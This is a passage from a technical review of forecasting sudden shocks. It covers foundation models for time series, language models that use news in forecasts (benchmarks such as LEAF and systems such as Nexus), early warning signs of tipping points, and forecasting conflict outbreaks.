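The results for economic crises are mixed. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests forecasts of New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead. From 2020 to 2022, repeating the last value had an average error of 6.4 percentage points, while the largest version of Moirai, a foundation model, had an error of 2.5. In 2023 and 2024, however, another foundation model, TimeGPT, had almost three times the error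 of repeating the last value, and ARIMA, a standard statistical method, had about twice.

Moirai's result is surprisingly good, since its only input was past growth, which gave no sign of the pandemic. Some of the advantage may be genuine, because annual growth tends to jump a year after a collapse. But the training data may also have included the outcomes it was forecasting.

The same doubt applies to other promising results. *BISTRO* (2026) describes a model from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The model correctly forecast that the inflation of 2021 would persist, while standard models predicted a return to the average. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) describe another study in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian VAR, by the most in crises. They point out that none of these earlier tests fully excluded both later outcomes and later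 revisions of the data.

To prevent such leaks, they trained a much smaller model on artificial series, some with sudden jumps and changes of regime. They then adapted it using simulations based only on the data available at each forecast date. Across US economic series and forecast horizons, it beat a simple autoregression, which forecasts each series from its own last value, in about 80% of comparisons. It also matched or beat Chronos-2. Foundation models can therefore do well without leaked data, but the 80% figure combines calm and turbulent periods, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is in a crisis.

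Foundation models can also have the fault that Hendry described. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found that three of these models tend to forecast too close to the historical average, even on simple trends and cycles. On a scale where 0.5 means no bias toward the average, Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80.

Information from other series could counteract this bias, but the models don't always use it well. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that, on German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, the model was about as accurate as standard statistical methods when it forecast each series alone, and significantly better when it also had related price series. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a more direct signal, the flow of the Delaware River about 14 hours upstream of the forecast location. Its error fell by 6%, while a small linear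 model's error fell by 24%, which made the two nearly equally accurate.

In a more extreme test, the extra input was the future price of Nvidia shares, which was also what the models had to forecast. The linear model's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by only 6%, though the linear model had the advantage of training on each task. When the researchers trained Chronos-2 further on artificial series with leading indicators, its errors on such series fell by 17–24%, so the model can learn to use an advance signal to some extent.

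## Does news make sudden moves more predictable?

The extra inputs in those tests were numbers, but news of a strike, a bank failure or a new tariff usually reaches forecasters as text. Language models can now read that text and use it in a forecast. How much this helps predict sudden moves depends on how often news causes them and how often the news comes out before the move is over. Economists have mostly studied these questions using share prices, because exchanges record the time of every trade and news agencies record the time of every story.

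### News behind large price moves

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), Cutler, Poterba and Summers measured how much of the variation in US share returns they could attribute to economic news, such as surprises in output or inflation. They found it hard to explain more than about a third. They also looked up newspaper accounts of the 50 largest daily moves since the Second World War and could find no major news on many of those days. On 19 October 1987, for example, the market fell by about 20%, and the newspaper blamed worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, which were hardly new. They then listed 49 major political and world events. On those days the market rose or fell by about 1.5% on average, compared with 0.6% on a typical day.

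*Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) compared minute-by-minute share prices with news feeds. Neither company news nor market-wide news explained how often or how far prices jumped. Volatility stayed high after a jump but tended to fall after a news story, so the two seemed to be different kinds of event. Very large trades didn't explain the jumps either. Joulin and colleagues suggested that most jumps happen when few people are offering to buy or sell near the current price, so even ordinary orders can move it a long way.

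Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Information, Trading, and Volatility*, found a much larger role for news. They used text analysis to separate stories with information about a company's value from the many without any. The informative stories accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight and 12.4% during trading hours.

*What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) uses next-day newspaper reports to classify the causes of more than 8,000 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets. Newspapers attributed a larger share of upward than downward jumps to government policy. Markets tended to be calmer after jumps with a clear explanation.

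These results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A company's own news can move its share price a lot, but the effect largely cancels out across an index of hundreds of companies. Many companies publish their earnings while the exchange is closed, which helps explain why news accounts for four times as much of the volatility overnight as during the day. Over a minute, the order in which buyers and sellers happen to arrive can move a price, but much of that effect disappears over a day.

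The studies also define news differently. A list of economic surprises omits most of what newspapers print, while a raw news feed includes many stories that no investor would act on. The newspaper method links market moves to news most readily, because it relies on explanations that journalists wrote after the market closed. A journalist explaining a 3% fall can nearly always find bad news from that day, and could probably have found good news if the market had risen.

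### Why an explanation is not a forecast

Even if news accompanied most jumps, a forecaster might not be able to use it to predict them. Suppose a share jumps on five of the 250 trading days in a year, and four of those five days have notable news about the company. If notable news appears on 80 days a year, the chance of a jump is 5% on those days and 0.6% on the other 170. News is therefore a useful sign of risk, but a forecaster who predicted a jump on every day with notable news would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

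Even the 5% is useful only if the story comes before the price move. If the price moves within seconds of an announcement, a forecast made the evening before can't include the story, and one made a minute later comes after most of the move. Sometimes the story is itself a report of the price move, such as a sharp fall. The news can also leave the direction of the move unclear. A company may report record profits and still lose value because investors expected more.

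An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how strongly hindsight can make news look predictive. To check that the news in their LEAF benchmark was relevant, they selected stories by whether their tone matched the direction of the later price move, and varied the share of matching stories from none to all. The model's errors fell as that share rose, with a correlation of −0.97. This is a reasonable check of relevance, but nobody could select stories this way before the price moved. Journalists can make the same kind of selection when they explain a move afterwards.

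Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. The model that collected the news for LEAF generated a reason why each event should affect the quantity being forecast, but specialists accepted only 52 of the 300 reasons they reviewed. A common fault was assuming that broad industry news would determine the price of one product.

### Three ways to use text in a forecast

One approach is to convert the numbers and the text into a shared representation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, a study from Amazon, describe the usual design. One network turns the past values z into a list of numbers, another turns the text x into a list of the same length, and a third network forecasts from the combination. If the lists are simply added, then

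forecast = g(a(z) + b(x)),

where a, b and g are the three networks. Training might teach b to convert a report of a strike into numbers that lower the forecast of factory output. But the model has to learn this from past reports and outcomes, so rare events are a problem here too.

Direct prompting avoids this training. The user puts the past values and the text in one prompt and asks a language model for the next values. The model can then draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that solar panels produce no power at night. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, was an early test of this approach. It has 71 types of forecasting task, all designed so that a good forecast requires the text. In one, the researchers changed a cash machine's real withdrawals to zero for some days and stated in the text that the machine would be out of service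 then.

Adding the text cut the error score of Llama-3.1-405B, the best model in that test, by 67%. Without it, the language models no longer had a clear lead over numerical models. They also occasionally made very large errors. GPT-4o had the best average rank but a much worse average score than Llama, because a few of its forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the actual values.

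The third approach uses language models as agents that select the relevant news. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *From News to Forecast*, developed an early version:

1. An agent lists the kinds of events that could affect the series, such as a heatwave for electricity demand, and selects matching stories from the right place and period.
2. A language model that the researchers have trained further on past cases reads the selected stories with the past values and writes the forecast digit by digit.
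3. Another agent compares the errors on held-out data with all the news from the period, looks for stories that the first agent missed, and revises the selection rules.

This review uses known outcomes, so it can only take place during development. The system can learn from it that a type of story matters, but only after such a story has coincided with a large error. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) refine the method in *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*. They train one model to estimate how much detail to keep from each article, based on how much the forecast worsens when the article is heavily shortened. Another model ranks additional articles by how likely they are to reduce the error. These changes reduced the number of review rounds by about 25% on average.

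### How Nexus combines news with a numerical forecast

Language models are better at interpreting events than at extending a numerical pattern. *NEXUS* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore handles the two tasks separately and combines the results with a formula.

In Nexus, a language model first examines the history of the series alongside dated news and records past changes in behaviour, their apparent causes, and recurring factors. It then chooses a numerical model, such as Chronos-2, or writes a small forecasting program. That model or program produces the anchor, a forecast from past values alone.

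The language model next makes two forecasts that use the news. For the "macro" forecast, it decides the overall direction and turning points before writing any numbers. If it attributes a turning point to an event, it must quote a report from before the forecast date. For the "micro" forecast, it predicts the whole period step by step, focusing on immediate events. Nexus tests both methods on earlier periods and revises the instructions after large errors.

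The last stage weights each forecast by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its past errors. For a single time step, let π be the anchor and s² its error variance, and let q₁ and q₂ be the macro and micro forecasts with error variances v₁ and v₂. The combined forecast is

[π/(0.25s²) + q₁/v₁ + q₂/v₂] / [1/(0.25s²) + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂].

The factor of 0.25 gives the anchor four times the weight that its past errors alone would justify. The full version uses matrices to forecast all the time steps together, because an error in one hour tends to carry over into the next.

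Suppose the anchor predicts 10°C for tomorrow morning, but a report of an approaching cold front leads the language model to predict much lower temperatures.

| Forecast | Temperature | Past error variance | Precision used | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 10°C | 4 | 1/(0.25 × 4) = 1 | 50% |
| Macro | 4°C | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 25% |
| Micro | 2°C | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 25% |

The combined forecast is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5°C. Without the factor of 0.25, the anchor would have only 20% of the weight and the forecast would be 4.4°C. Das and colleagues found that the exact factor mattered little on average. Values from 0.05 to 2 changed the overall error by at most 3.4%.

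The cold front also shows a weakness of the formula, which bases its weights on errors in earlier periods, most of them presumably ordinary. On the day of a shock, the anchor may be far less reliable than usual, but it keeps its normal weight and limits how far the forecast moves. The formula also treats the errors of the macro and micro forecasts as independent, although both forecasts come from the same language model and the same news. If the model misinterprets a report, both may be wrong in the same direction.

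### What the tests found

The broadest comparison gives little reason to expect text to help everywhere. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tested shared representations and direct prompting on 14 datasets from fields such as health, energy and retail. Models without text had the lowest squared error on six datasets, shared representations on six, and direct prompting on two. By average absolute error, models without text were best on seven. Adding text to Chronos, the best numerical model, made no statistically significant difference. The language models in this study are now old, so the weak results for prompting are poor evidence about current ones.

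Tan and colleagues tested how well 16 newer models forecast the probability of an event, the direction of a trend, and the exact future values of a series. For each target, such as New York's electricity demand, a search agent collected date-stamped news. Access to this news improved the proprietary models' trend forecasts by about 30% and their event forecasts by about 25%. The table shows how often one of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5, correctly predicted whether a quantity would rise, fall or stay about the same.

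| Target | Past values only | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, three days ahead | 45.9% | 69.3% |
| Electricity demand, three days ahead | 50.6% | 64.7% |
| Large companies' shares, one day ahead | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Mid-sized companies' shares, six months ahead | 54.7% | 59.8% |

The improvement for mid-sized companies is within the margin of error. Relative gains can also look impressive when a model starts from very low accuracy. On the same six-month task, Grok 4.20's accuracy more than quadrupled, from 6% to 27%, but was still below the 33% expected from random guessing.

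None of the models predicted exact share or commodity prices better than a forecast that repeated the last price. Three days ahead, that forecast's average error for shares was 2.54%, compared with 2.61% for the best language model with news. Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast share prices less accurately with the news than without it.

Nexus did better than numerical models on the same benchmark, but the margin varied widely by target. The table compares it with the best numerical foundation model for each target. Temperature errors are in degrees, and the others are percentages of the actual value.

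| Target | Nexus | Best numerical foundation model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, next 72 hours | 1.97°C | 2.66°C | 26% |
| Electricity demand, next 72 hours | 5.3% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Share prices, three days | 1.96% | 2.04% | 4% |
| Share prices, seven days | 2.99% | 3.11% | 4% |
| Commodity prices, three days | 2.49% | 2.60% | 4% |
| Commodity prices, seven days | 3.43% | 3.70% | 7% |

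News accounts for only part of this improvement. For electricity, a rival system that chooses among numerical models by their past errors achieved about half of the reduction. Nexus also had slightly lower overall error than the best numerical model on health and sales series with no text, although the language model may have seen those series in training. Much of the benefit comes from combining several forecasts. On temperature, the combination had 21% lower error than the best of its three components, and a version with equal weights and no tuning on earlier periods was only 4% worse than the full system.

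Das and colleagues did not compare Nexus with repeating the last price, which weakens the evidence for its gains on prices. Its errors on the four price targets were 4–9% lower than those of Chronos-2. But in the tests by Tan and colleagues, which covered different dates for shares, repeating the last price was 6–11% better than Chronos-2. Nexus may therefore be no better than repeating the last price. On seven-day share prices, some models that used only past prices did slightly better than Nexus, because they had trained on that kind of data.

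The largest gains came when the text described the shock directly. GIFT-CTX has 245 forecasting problems, each with a description of an anomaly, a lasting change or an upcoming event. About half are real series from *Context is Key*, and the researchers constructed the rest from another benchmark. Errors count three times as much in the period that the description concerns. Nexus had an error of 0.052, compared with 0.193 for Chronos-2, which could not use the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.068 without the rest of Nexus, so the language model and the description account for most of the improvement. An older model, GPT-5.2, had the descriptions but did worse than Chronos-2, with an error of 0.247.

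The histories in GIFT-CTX were too short to estimate past errors, so Nexus could not use its precision weights. Instead, it averaged the macro and micro forecasts and left out the anchor, which would have pulled the forecasts back towards the old pattern. Nexus therefore got its best result on sudden changes without the anchor.

Known events can be just as useful in business. *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts online orders in 160 regions of four countries. A language model reads the company's records of promotions and holidays and writes a short summary for each future date, and a separate numerical model uses these summaries to forecast orders. During Ramadan, for example, orders rise sharply before the festival at the end of the month, then collapse as people celebrate. The table shows the average error during promotions and holidays, on a standardized scale.

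| Forecast | Without event information | With event information |
|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | 1.55 | 0.67 |
| Two days ahead | 1.97 | 0.60 |
| Three days ahead | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| Four days ahead | 3.63 | 0.62 |

Errors more than doubled between the first and fourth day without the event information, but barely changed when it was included. The design of the model also mattered, since the best of the other models given the same summaries had an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.62 for EventCast. Two of those other models did worse one day ahead with the summaries than without them.

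News was much less useful in a study of electricity prices. *NSW-EPNews* (Bi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of the next day's half-hourly prices in New South Wales, Australia, using the previous day's prices, temperatures and market news. News added little to standard statistical and machine-learning models. It modestly improved forecasts by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, but their average error sometimes exceeded 100 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. The two models also invented prices or copied the previous day's. Some of the news came from a website that analyses the market, and an article explaining yesterday's price spike may add little to a model that already has yesterday's prices.

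### When text adds information

These results suggest that text helps when it contains information that past values lack and that the market price does not yet reflect. The Amazon study tested the first condition with artificial series. In one version, a trend changed where the forecast began, and only the text gave its new direction. In another, the trend changed earlier, so the past values already showed the new direction. Zhang and colleagues did the same for seasonal patterns and spikes. The table shows the squared errors.

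| Feature that changes | Only in the text: no text | Only in the text: with text | Also in the numbers: no text | Also in the numbers: with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Seasonal pattern | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.85 | 3.27 | 5.80 | 5.71 |

Text made little difference when the numbers already contained the same information. When only the text contained it, the error fell by 41% for trends and 97% for seasonal patterns, but by only 15% for spikes, the closest of the three to a shock. A model has to predict both the time and the height of a spike correctly, and getting either wrong leaves a large squared error.

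Weather reports meet the first condition particularly well, because many of them contain other forecasts. The "events" in LEAF include storm warnings and temperature outlooks from the US National Weather Service, which draws on physics-based models of the atmosphere. A language model that reads such a warning gets a much better forecast than it could make from two weeks of past temperatures. The 26% improvement in temperature forecasts therefore shows that Nexus can use written expert forecasts. Neither LEAF study compares its results with the weather service's own numerical forecasts, the natural benchmark.

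New information also makes a forecast's errors less like those of other forecasts, which makes the forecast worth combining with them. If two forecasts have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance (1 + ρ)/2 times as large. For temperature and electricity, Das and colleagues found correlations of 0.31–0.51 between the news-based forecasts and the numerical models. At a correlation of 0.4, averaging reduces the typical error by 16%. For shares and commodities, the correlations among all the forecasts were 0.78–0.88. At 0.83, averaging reduces the typical error by only 4%. The results for Nexus show a similar difference.

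Prices behave this way because people trade on news. If investors learn that a factory will close, they sell the company's shares straight away, so the price already reflects the story by the time a daily model processes it. The temperature in Chicago, by contrast, does not change because people have read the forecast. Public news can add to the information a model has in both cases, but the price of a heavily traded share usually reflects that news already. Later changes in the price come mostly from news that nobody has yet, so it is hard to make a better forecast than the last price.

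Markets may still take time to absorb complicated news. Tan and colleagues asked models to rate how predictable each share was before forecasting its direction. With news, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly forecast the next day's direction for 52% of the shares it rated most predictable, but only 35% of those it rated least predictable. Without news, its ratings didn't indicate how accurate its forecasts would be. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, but more weakly. News may therefore help a model judge which forecasts are more reliable, even if it improves average accuracy only slightly. The result doesn't show that anyone could profit from these forecasts, because it ignores trading costs and the size of the moves.

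### Forecasts after the news and before it

Most of these systems forecast the consequences of an event after somebody has announced or reported it. The company behind EventCast plans its own promotions, and GIFT-CTX gives the model a description of the shock. The text in *Context is Key* includes the days when the cash machine will be out of service. In these tests, the model has to work out the event's size, timing and effects from the text, but it does not have to foresee the event.

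Forecasting consequences well is still valuable because a model that uses news can adjust its first forecast after a change in the law, while the corrections in the previous section can adjust to a shift only after at least one large error. The evidence for this is strongest for planned events such as promotions, because a company may have records of dozens of similar ones. It is weaker for accidents and political crises, where early reports may be wrong and there are few earlier cases for estimating the size of the effect.

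LEAF also includes a task in which models forecast the events themselves. Tan and colleagues took questions from the prediction market Polymarket, on subjects such as elections and interest-rate decisions, and had the models forecast each one at six points before it closed. The table shows the average Brier scores at the earliest and latest points.

| Model | Earliest forecast: no news | Earliest forecast: with news | Last tenth of the period: no news | Last tenth of the period: with news |
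|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.478 | 0.434 | 0.517 | 0.255 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.288 |

News lowered both models' scores by only 9% at the start, but by 51% and 35% near the end. By then, reports may have made the outcome fairly clear, as when a central bank's officials signal a decision days before they announce it. A forecaster would also score 0.25 by giving every actual outcome a probability of 50%. The scoring is also flawed because the researchers asked each model only for the probability of the outcome that happened. A model that gave high probabilities to everything would do well, so part of the gain could come from news making the models give higher probabilities in general.

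The models also rarely forecast large moves in share prices, and adding news made little difference. In the five-category task for mid-sized companies, 73% of the actual moves were rises or falls of more than 15%. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted such moves 12% of the time from past prices alone and 16% of the time with news. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted them less than 1% of the time in both cases.

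## Do some shocks give measurable warning before they happen?

News-based systems mostly work once an event is known, so earlier warning has to come from conditions before the event, such as the magnetic changes that the solar flare model uses. But that model had to be trained on past flares. Researchers have also looked for warning signs that different kinds of systems share, which would help even where no collapse is on record.

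### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system into a very different state, often irreversibly. A lake can take in fertilizer from nearby farms for decades and stay clear, then fill with algae within a few years. As the lake approaches the threshold, the processes that keep it clear get weaker, so it may need weeks to recover from a storm when it once needed days. Scientists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down."

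Small disturbances hit the lake all the time, so if each one fades more slowly, their effects build up. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregression,

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a new random disturbance and φ is the persistence, the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If the disturbances have a variance of 1, the series has a variance of 1/(1 − φ²). The correlation between successive values, called the autocorrelation, equals φ.

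| Persistence (and autocorrelation) | Steps until half of a disturbance has faded | Variance of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The disturbances are the same size in every row, so the extra variance comes entirely from slower recovery. A scientist can therefore calculate the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window of recent data and check whether both are rising.

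Detecting a rise in persistence takes a lot of data. The scientist needs about 460 observations in each window for a rise from 0.9 in one window to 0.95 in the next to be twice its standard error. With monthly measurements, each window takes 38 years, and the lake may tip before the second one is complete.

Other changes can look like slowing down. If the persistence stays at 0.5 but the disturbances double in size, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.3, as it would if the persistence had risen to 0.9. The autocorrelation would stay at 0.5, which would distinguish the two cases, but autocorrelation can also rise for other reasons, such as longer storms. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) warns that confounding mechanisms can also keep scientists from detecting a signal.

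The indicators can even move the wrong way. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, notes that autocorrelation and variance fall before the circulation collapses in a well-studied simulation. Another indicator, based on the slowest-fading pattern in the circulation, gave an alarm 77 years before the collapse, while one based on freshwater transport gave an alarm 29 years before. But a blind test on the part of the simulation where the circulation recovers did not confirm the alarm rule, so the 77-year warning may not hold in other cases.

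### Collapses that come without warning

Critical slowing down occurs when gradually changing conditions bring a system closer to its threshold. But a single flood could tip a lake that was nowhere near its threshold by washing in years' worth of fertilizer. The lake's variance and autocorrelation would have given no warning, because it was recovering normally until then. Researchers call this noise-induced tipping. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to adapt, although it would have survived the same change over a longer period.

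Noise-induced tipping also makes the historical evidence for warning signs look stronger than it is, because researchers often study systems they already know collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and selected the runs that tipped by chance. The usual indicators gave false warnings more often in these runs than they should have. A chance collapse often takes several disturbances in the same direction, which can look like rising autocorrelation. A researcher who studies only collapses may therefore find a "warning" before one that happened by chance. Experiments with several copies of the same system avoid this bias because they include copies that didn't collapse.

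The fallacy in the title is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if the conclusion is true with the chance that the conclusion is true given the evidence. Even if 80% of collapsed lakes had shown rising variance beforehand, the chance that a lake with rising variance will collapse could be far below 80% if many stable lakes also have rising variance.

### Learning from simulated collapses

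Real collapses are too rare to train a neural network, so Thomas Bury and colleagues used simulated ones in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021). They relied on a mathematical result that very different systems behave alike close to a tipping point, so a few standard forms cover most of them. They trained a classifier on series from a large collection of simulated models, some approaching a tipping point and some not. They then tested it on systems it had never seen, including 268 real and simulated series from ecology, climate, epidemics and engineering. It detected more tipping points than variance and autocorrelation, with fewer false alarms. It could also predict some features of the new state, such as whether the system would settle down or oscillate.

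Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, extended the method to systems that change in separate steps, such as a heart from beat to beat. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) uses a neural network to detect flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, predict when a system will tip, using a method that accepts measurements taken at irregular intervals, which are common in real data.

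Tests on real records are still small. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* describes EWSNet, another classifier trained on simulations, only one of which modeled the atmosphere. It classified six of eight real climate records correctly. With so few records, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 97%, and the paper says that EWSNet is not a universal indicator of tipping points. Tests on known climate shifts also can't show how often a classifier would raise false alarms in a stable climate.

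False alarms remain the main weakness of early warnings. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), deep-learning classifiers can warn earlier than critical slowing down but are prone to false positives, especially on cases unlike their training data. They sometimes assign a probability of 1 to a tipping point long before it happens.

Part of the overconfidence may come from how common collapses are in the training data. Suppose three quarters of the simulated series end in a tipping point, but only 1% of the systems that scientists monitor do. The classifier's odds would then be about 300 times too high, and the correction that King and Zeng use for wars would lower a forecast of 95% to 6%.

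*From trends to optimized forecasts* also reports that some newer models, trained only on gradual approaches to a threshold, perform reasonably well on rate-induced and noise-induced tipping. The objection about single large disturbances still applies, because a model may detect a shift already under way when a system tips after several smaller disturbances, but it would give no warning of one sudden flood.

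### Forecasting a collapse the model has never seen

A classifier learns from collapses in other systems. Another approach is to train a model on one system's behavior before it tips, then run the model forward to predict whether that system will collapse.

Reservoir computing can learn such a model with little computing, because it uses a large network with fixed random connections and trains only the output. In one version, the network also receives the value of an outside condition, such as the amount of fertilizer entering the lake. Researchers train it at several values where the system is stable, then raise the value beyond the training range and see whether the network predicts a collapse. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that machine-learning methods of this general kind had predicted tipping points in standard test systems, and some of the systems' behaviour afterwards. *Anticipating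 tipping in spatiotemporal systems with machine learning* (Deb, 2026) applies reservoir computing to systems that vary across space, using only part of the data to reduce the computing needed.

This kind of extrapolation works only if the network can correctly extend the outside condition's effect beyond its training data. The researchers also have to know which condition matters and measure it, and a real climate may have many such conditions.

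Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026), a news release from October, publicized a method that handles the problem differently. The underlying paper is by Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on simulations of the system from before the tipping point, so that it learns to predict the next short period from the preceding ones.
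2. Feed each prediction back into the network to forecast far ahead.
3. Check whether the forecast obeys a known physical law, such as the conservation of mass. If it breaks the law by more than a set amount, forecast a tipping point at that time.

The method uses a neural network's errors as a signal. Past the tipping point, conditions are unlike any in the network's training data, so its predictions go wrong, and some are physically impossible. Forecasters can detect the impossible ones without waiting for the real outcome.

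Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues ran their main climate test on a simplified model of low clouds over the ocean, which break up suddenly when carbon dioxide gets high enough. They simulated 150 runs of 20 years each, using 45 for training, 100 to set the alarm threshold, and five for testing. In the test run they present, the method forecast the loss of cloud 2.45 years ahead, with an error of about 10 days. It needed only one of the cloud model's five equations, the one for conservation of mass. The usual indicators did badly on the same system, with autocorrelation showing no upward trend in any of the five variables and variance rising in only one.

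They also simulated air flowing over a wing that tilts upwards until it stalls and loses lift. A network trained only on smoother flow could still forecast the stall in more turbulent flow. But when the wing tilted about 15 times faster than in the main test, all three types of network tended to give the alarm after the stall had happened, at the strict alarm settings in the study.

The alarm threshold comes with a guarantee about false alarms. The researchers measure how badly the network breaks the physical law in n held-out cases from before the tipping point, and set the threshold from those errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed distribution of errors is within

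ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one at every point. They can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below ε. At 95% confidence, 1,000 held-out cases allow a guarantee of 4.3%, and a guarantee of 1% takes about 18,400.

The cloud test used a false-alarm limit of 7% for each forecast. If the actual rate were 7% and the forecasts were independent, 20 forecasts would have a 77% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are hard to avoid on long runs except at the strictest setting. At that setting, two of the three networks correctly gave no alarm in a test where the wing tilted back before stalling.

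These results are promising for systems with a known law and plenty of simulations. The real climate is a harder case because it has only one history. Carbon dioxide in the cloud simulations also rose by 10% a year, many times faster than it does now. The method can also miss a collapse if the network's errors look plausible, as FourCastNet's underestimates of strong cyclones did.

### Disturbances that grow before an extreme event

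Many extreme events are brief bursts, after which the system returns to normal. Growth in small disturbances may be the useful warning sign for these events. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis tested this in *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (2026) on a standard simulation of turbulence. The fluid usually loses energy at a fairly steady rate, but occasionally the rate rises sharply. They counted a burst as extreme if the rate was more than two standard deviations above its average.

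Their warning sign is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. If the fastest-growing small disturbance has grown by a factor G over the last T units of time, the exponent is

Λ = ln(G) / T.

A disturbance that grows 20-fold over five time units gives an exponent of 0.6. Calculating the exponent directly would mean tracking disturbances in thousands of directions. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis found that six directions were enough if they kept adjusting these towards the fastest growth. They trained a neural network on 210,000 snapshots to model how the flow changes, without using the equations of the fluid, and trained a second network to forecast the energy loss from the recent history of the exponent.

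Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis compared the exponent with an established warning sign, a drop in the strength of one large-scale wave in the flow. They measured precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of events that are predicted. The exponent gave a better combination of the two at every lead time from 2 to 15 time units. At 10 units, its forecasts closely matched the timing and size of the bursts. At 15, they still predicted most of the large bursts but gave somewhat more false alarms, while forecasts from the older sign mostly no longer matched the timing.

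The comparison shows that information about the mechanism can extend the warning time. But the test also made prediction easier by giving the model data on the whole flow at every moment and many bursts to train on. A forecaster with only a few weather stations or a single price series could not calculate the exponent this way.

### Conflict in peaceful countries

Conflict forecasters have no conservation law to check a forecast against and cannot simulate thousands of realistic civil wars, so they have to learn from past outbreaks. Recent violence strongly predicts more violence, which can make a model look better at anticipating new wars than it is.

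Suppose a test covers 1,000 country-years. In 100 of them, the country has had recent violence, and a new outbreak occurs in 40. In the other 900, the country has been peaceful, and an outbreak occurs in nine. A rule that warns about every country with recent violence catches 40 of the 49 outbreaks, so its recall is 82% and its precision is 40%. It misses all nine outbreaks in peaceful countries, where a warning would be most valuable because there may still be time to prevent violence.

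In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) studied how to predict outbreaks of conflict in countries without recent violence, where the record of past conflict offers little help. They used a topic model, which sorts text into subjects by the words that tend to appear together, to summarize more than four million newspaper articles. A random forest then estimated each country's risk from the mix of subjects in its news. The news topics gave useful forecasts even in countries without recent violence. A rise in reports of tension can signal risk, and so can a fall in reports on subjects that usually go with stability.

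In an earlier paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), Mueller and Rauh tested whether such a model merely learns which countries are often at war. They used only changes in each country's news over time, so a country's permanently high risk could not help the model. The topics still predicted when conflict would begin and were particularly useful when risk rose in a previously peaceful country.

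### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a good model will raise mostly false alarms about peaceful countries, because outbreaks there are so rare. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate (the share of quiet cases that set off an alarm), then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

If 1% of 10,000 country-months come just before an outbreak, a model with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate gives 80 correct warnings from those 100 months and 990 false ones from the other 9,900. Only 7.5% of its warnings are therefore correct. The table compares this with three other cases.

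| Base rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 198 | 20% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 80 | 79 | 50% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

The models in the first and last rows are equally good at telling outbreaks from quiet months, but their precision differs tenfold because the base rates differ. Researchers often report AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen outbreak than to a randomly chosen quiet month. AUC would be the same in both rows, so a high AUC doesn't mean that most warnings are correct.

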